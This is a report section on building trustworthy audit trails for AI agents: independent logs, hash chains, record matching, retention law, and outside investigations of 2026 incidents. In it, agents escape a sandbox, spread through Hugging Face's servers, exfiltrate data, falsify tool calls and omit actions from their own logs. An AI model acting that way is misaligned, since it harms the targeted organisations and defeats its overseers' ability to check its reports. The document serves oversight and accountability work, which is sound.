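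## What kind of record can be relied on?

Agreement between two records is good evidence only when they have different writers, because records with the same writer can miss the same events. For example, if a harness writes both a transcript and a summary of each run, a command the harness cannot detect will be missing from both, and the two will still agree.

### What an audit trail needs

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) discusses a firm whose agent sends documents by email. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's own log might show an approval for every email it lists, but the agent could have left out an email that nobody approved.

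Zhao proves that no way of reading that log can solve the problem. If the claim is true for some month, one additional unapproved email that the agent does not log would make it false but leave the log unchanged. Any method of checking the log must therefore give the same answer in both cases, so a method that confirms the claim in the first case is wrong in the second.

The audit trail therefore has to come from a system the agent can't alter, for the same reason that a reference monitor has to be tamper-proof. The firm could use the log of its mail gateway, the server that passes email to the outside world. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an operator runs its own log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. That might concern a customer or regulator more than a firm checking its own agents.

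The audit trail also has to cover every way the agent can act. If the agent can open a webmail site in a browser, it can send email that never passes through the gateway. Blocking a route like this is often easier than logging it.

Each entry has to identify the individual agent and describe the action in enough detail to match it to its approval. Zhao notes that a draft internet standard on identity for AI agents requires logs to include the action requested, but doesn't require details such as an email's recipient. Without the recipient, an auditor can't tell whether the approval was for that email or another one.

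An investigator needs an independent record to compare with the agent's log. In Zhao's example, the gateway recorded four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao advises calling such a question undecidable and naming the record that would have settled it, in this case an identifier for the program that sent the email.

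The firm's claim is much easier to disprove than to support. One email without a logged approval disproves it, provided the log of approvals is complete. To support it, an auditor has to match every email with an approval and show that no email could have bypassed the gateway.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

Operators can make a log tamper-evident with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short value called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the hash before it:

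hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i in the log, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end. hᵢ is the hash stored with eᵢ, and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry. The chain begins with a fixed value, h₀.

For example, a toy hash function joins the digits of the previous hash and the new entry, divides by 97, and keeps the remainder. The starting hash, h₀, is 25, and a log records that an agent downloaded 12 files, then 43, then 7. The first hash is the remainder of 2512 ÷ 97, which is 87. The next is the remainder of 8743 ÷ 97, which is 13, and the last is the remainder of 1307 ÷ 97, which is 46. Someone then changes the 43 to 3.

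| Entry | Files originally recorded | Original hash | Files after the change | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 87 | 12 | 87 |
| 2 | 43 | 13 | 3 | 70 |
| 3 | 7 | 46 | 7 | 23 |

If the stored hashes are unchanged, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 70 for the second entry, where the log has 13. Replacing the 13 with 70 only moves the mismatch to the third entry. But someone who controls the whole log can replace both hashes to make the chain valid again. Only someone who kept a copy of the original final hash would notice that it changed from 46 to 23.

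The operator therefore has to send the latest hash to a place where nobody who controls the log can change it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks and records agents' permissions, suggests a public log or storage that does not allow deletion. It uses SHA-256, a hash function with about 10⁷⁷ possible values instead of 97. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for agents that design genetic sequences, also allows for an outside copy of the number of entries, because a chain with its last entries cut off is still valid. If the operator sends out copies once an hour, an intruder can still rewrite up to an hour of entries.

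*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey (1999), describes how to protect a log on a machine that an attacker may later take over. The machine shares a secret key with a trusted computer and uses it to authenticate each entry. After every entry, it replaces the key with a hash of the key and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work backwards to the earlier keys, so any change to the first 500 entries is detectable. The attacker can still write anything from entry 501 on. The method would suit a case like OpenAI's, in which agents gained administrator rights partway through the period investigators later had to reconstruct.

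### False and missing entries

A hash chain can reveal a later change to an entry, but not an entry that was false from the start or an event that never reached the log. If the agent in the toy example had made the log receive a 3 instead of a 43, the hashes would have been 87, 70 and 23 from the beginning, and the outside copy would also have been 23. If only the 12 and the 7 had been entered, the hashes would have been 87 and 74, and they would have passed every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a recorder built on hash chains, lists completeness as a non-goal for this reason.

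*Hearsay* (2026) tested a way to find such entries. Every harness has to call a model, so the researchers put a logging program between the two. This program writes each request and reply to a separate hash-chained ledger that the harness cannot alter. An automatic check then looks for events that appear in only one of the two records, the ledger or the harness's log.

According to Zhao, a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the researchers had planted, while the outside ledger flagged all 28. With only 28 cases, the ledger's true miss rate could still be around 10%. People or models who were given the ledger to read did not answer questions about the run any better. They mostly cited the agent's own words, and the ledger can prove that the model produced those words but not that they are true.

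A ledger of model traffic would probably have missed the falsified tool calls in the Hugging Face attack. The agents had replaced part of the system that executed their commands, so the harness presumably received the false result and passed it to the model, and the harness's log would have matched the ledger. To catch this, an operator also needs a record of which programs ran on the machine.

Chaining itself adds little delay. *AuditWeave* (2026), another recording system, handled about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core, or about 22 microseconds per event. That is 93 times as long as adding an event to a plain list, but a single call to a model usually takes thousands of times longer than recording a chained event.

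### Matching two records

Suppose a transcript accounts for 40 outbound requests from a sandbox, but the network gateway recorded 43. An investigator matches the requests one by one by destination, time and size. If all 40 have a match, the other three requests at the gateway need explaining.

One unmatched request might repeat a matched one a second after the server returned an error, which suggests that the download program retried automatically. Another might be a query to a time server that, according to the system log, the operating system makes every hour. A third might send two megabytes to an address that appears nowhere in the transcript, four hours after the final tool call. If the system log shows that one agent's seventeenth command started the program that sent the data, the investigator knows which agent to look at and where in its transcript to begin.

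The difference between the totals is only the minimum number of requests missing from the transcript. If the totals are 43 and 40 but only 38 requests match, the gateway has five that the transcript lacks, and the transcript has two that the gateway lacks. The two missing from the gateway may have failed before leaving the machine, bypassed the gateway, or never happened. An investigator who compared only the totals would not know to look for them.

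The gateway also has to be in the right place. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package server, a gateway between the agents and the server would have recorded requests to a permitted address. The server then sent the requests to outside sites, so OpenAI would have needed a log there too, with an identifier linking each outgoing request to the agent that caused it.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

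Hugging Face used this kind of matching to work out what the agents had done on its servers. While forcing the agents out, it recovered some of their logs from the Modal customer's sandbox they had used as a base. It then matched the commands in those logs with entries in its own platform logs. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's summary, which describes about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day.

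| Date in July 2026 | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

Most of these actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so a log of only successful commands would have omitted most of the attack, including the attempts that showed the agents which routes were closed.

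Much of what the agents sent was encrypted and split into pieces. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face says it first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. This took hours instead of the usual days and kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

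The agents' log could show that an agent had issued a command, and Hugging Face's log could show an effect on a server at the same moment. Because neither party wrote the other's log, a match between the two logs is strong evidence that the action happened. But the reconstruction contains only the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face could recover, and nobody knows what share of the total that is.

The reconstruction is less reliable on who acted and why. Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent", although METR later estimated that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face also inferred that the agent wanted to steal solutions, while METR thought the scorer mattered more. Neither of Hugging Face's two sources seems to have identified individual agents or included their reasoning.

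A third record covers part of the attack. A sponsored article in SC Media says a security company's monitoring found two public repositories where agents had stored tools and stolen files. The company catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. All were uploaded within about eight and a half hours on July 11 and 12, about 8% of the 108-hour campaign. The collection is useful because it did not come from OpenAI's or Hugging Face's logs, but it doesn't settle the agents' motives either. The company found that, judging by the tools alone, the attacker could have had much broader aims.

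### Storage, privacy and reading time

Transcripts take up little space. At about four bytes per token, a transcript of five million tokens is 20 megabytes, and 1,300 of them would fit on a phone. Complete system logs and copies of files take up far more. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes for its review of past incidents, which would cost $1 million a month to store at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte.

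The details that make a log useful also make it sensitive. An entry that lists an email's recipient and attachment can settle whether someone approved the email, but it also reveals who is writing to whom. Zhao recommends that the independent record keep only the fields needed to decide the claim.

*aiAuthZ* lets an operator erase old content without breaking the chain. The chain contains a hash of each piece of content, while the content is encrypted and stored separately. After the retention period, the operator deletes the content, and the remaining entries still show what the system decided and when. However, the hashes can still reveal some content. For example, anyone who suspects that a hash stands for a phone number can hash every possible number until one matches, unless the operator mixed in a secret random value. Erasing the content also prevents later investigators from reading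 it.

Reading the records can cost much more than keeping them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Matching records reduces the reading, because most entries need no further attention once matched. But if a million runs each left three unmatched requests, someone would have to explain three million of them. The operator would need rules to dismiss harmless requests, such as automatic retries, and an agent that learned the rules could try to make its requests look like retries.

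### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" relevant to identifying risks and monitoring how the systems work in use. Article 19 requires a system's provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the system.

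These duties have not started. Lawmakers postponed them in July 2026. According to Zhao, they will now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who has to write them, so a company might be able to comply with a log that its harness writes about itself. The rules also will not cover many agents, because whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, and a general coding assistant usually would not be. The Act exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it probably would not have applied to the evaluations behind the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

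Six months may also be too short. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the attack by the early version of Opus 4.6, and might never have found it if it had deleted its transcripts after six.

### Who may inspect the records

Companies' disclosures leave out much of what an outsider would need. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 public incidents collected by Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

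METR's investigation at OpenAI went much further, but within limits that OpenAI agreed to in advance. Wijk and colleagues were allowed to answer seven questions, including one that OpenAI added about whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the agents' behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope. METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

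Critics objected that the report was not independent, because OpenAI could remove material from it and could decline to invite METR again. METR took no payment except the API credits, but it concedes that it had future access in mind. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage companies from bringing in outsiders, and that this affected their judgement calls when drafting, editing and redacting it.

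They still stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI redacted nothing important apart from what the report notes. They also found OpenAI's staff forthcoming, and OpenAI twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data.

The report is good evidence that METR did not simply write what OpenAI wanted. It disclosed how incomplete OpenAI's first set of transcripts was and reported falsified tool calls that OpenAI's statement seems to deny. The restrictions on scope are the more serious problem, because METR could not make up for them by being candid about the questions it was allowed to answer.

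Anthropic offered broader terms for an investigation of its four cybersecurity incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

In September 2026, Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is unsuited to the role. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

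Anthropic announced the arrangement a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover.

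These terms address the objection about control over publication better than the one about independence, because Anthropic chose METR, and METR still depends on Anthropic to continue the arrangement. Six people are also very few for a company that had to search 481 million transcripts for its own review.

METR's published reviews of Anthropic were done under different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal risk report and worked under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the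 redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote, "We redacted a lot", and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own development. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgement instead of the evidence.

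The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from METR's investigation of Anthropic's four hacking incidents. METR does not appear to have published results from that investigation by early November. Outsiders can already examine one of the runs, because Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript. They can check Anthropic's account of the run against the transcript, but to check the transcript itself they would need logs from the systems that the model attacked.
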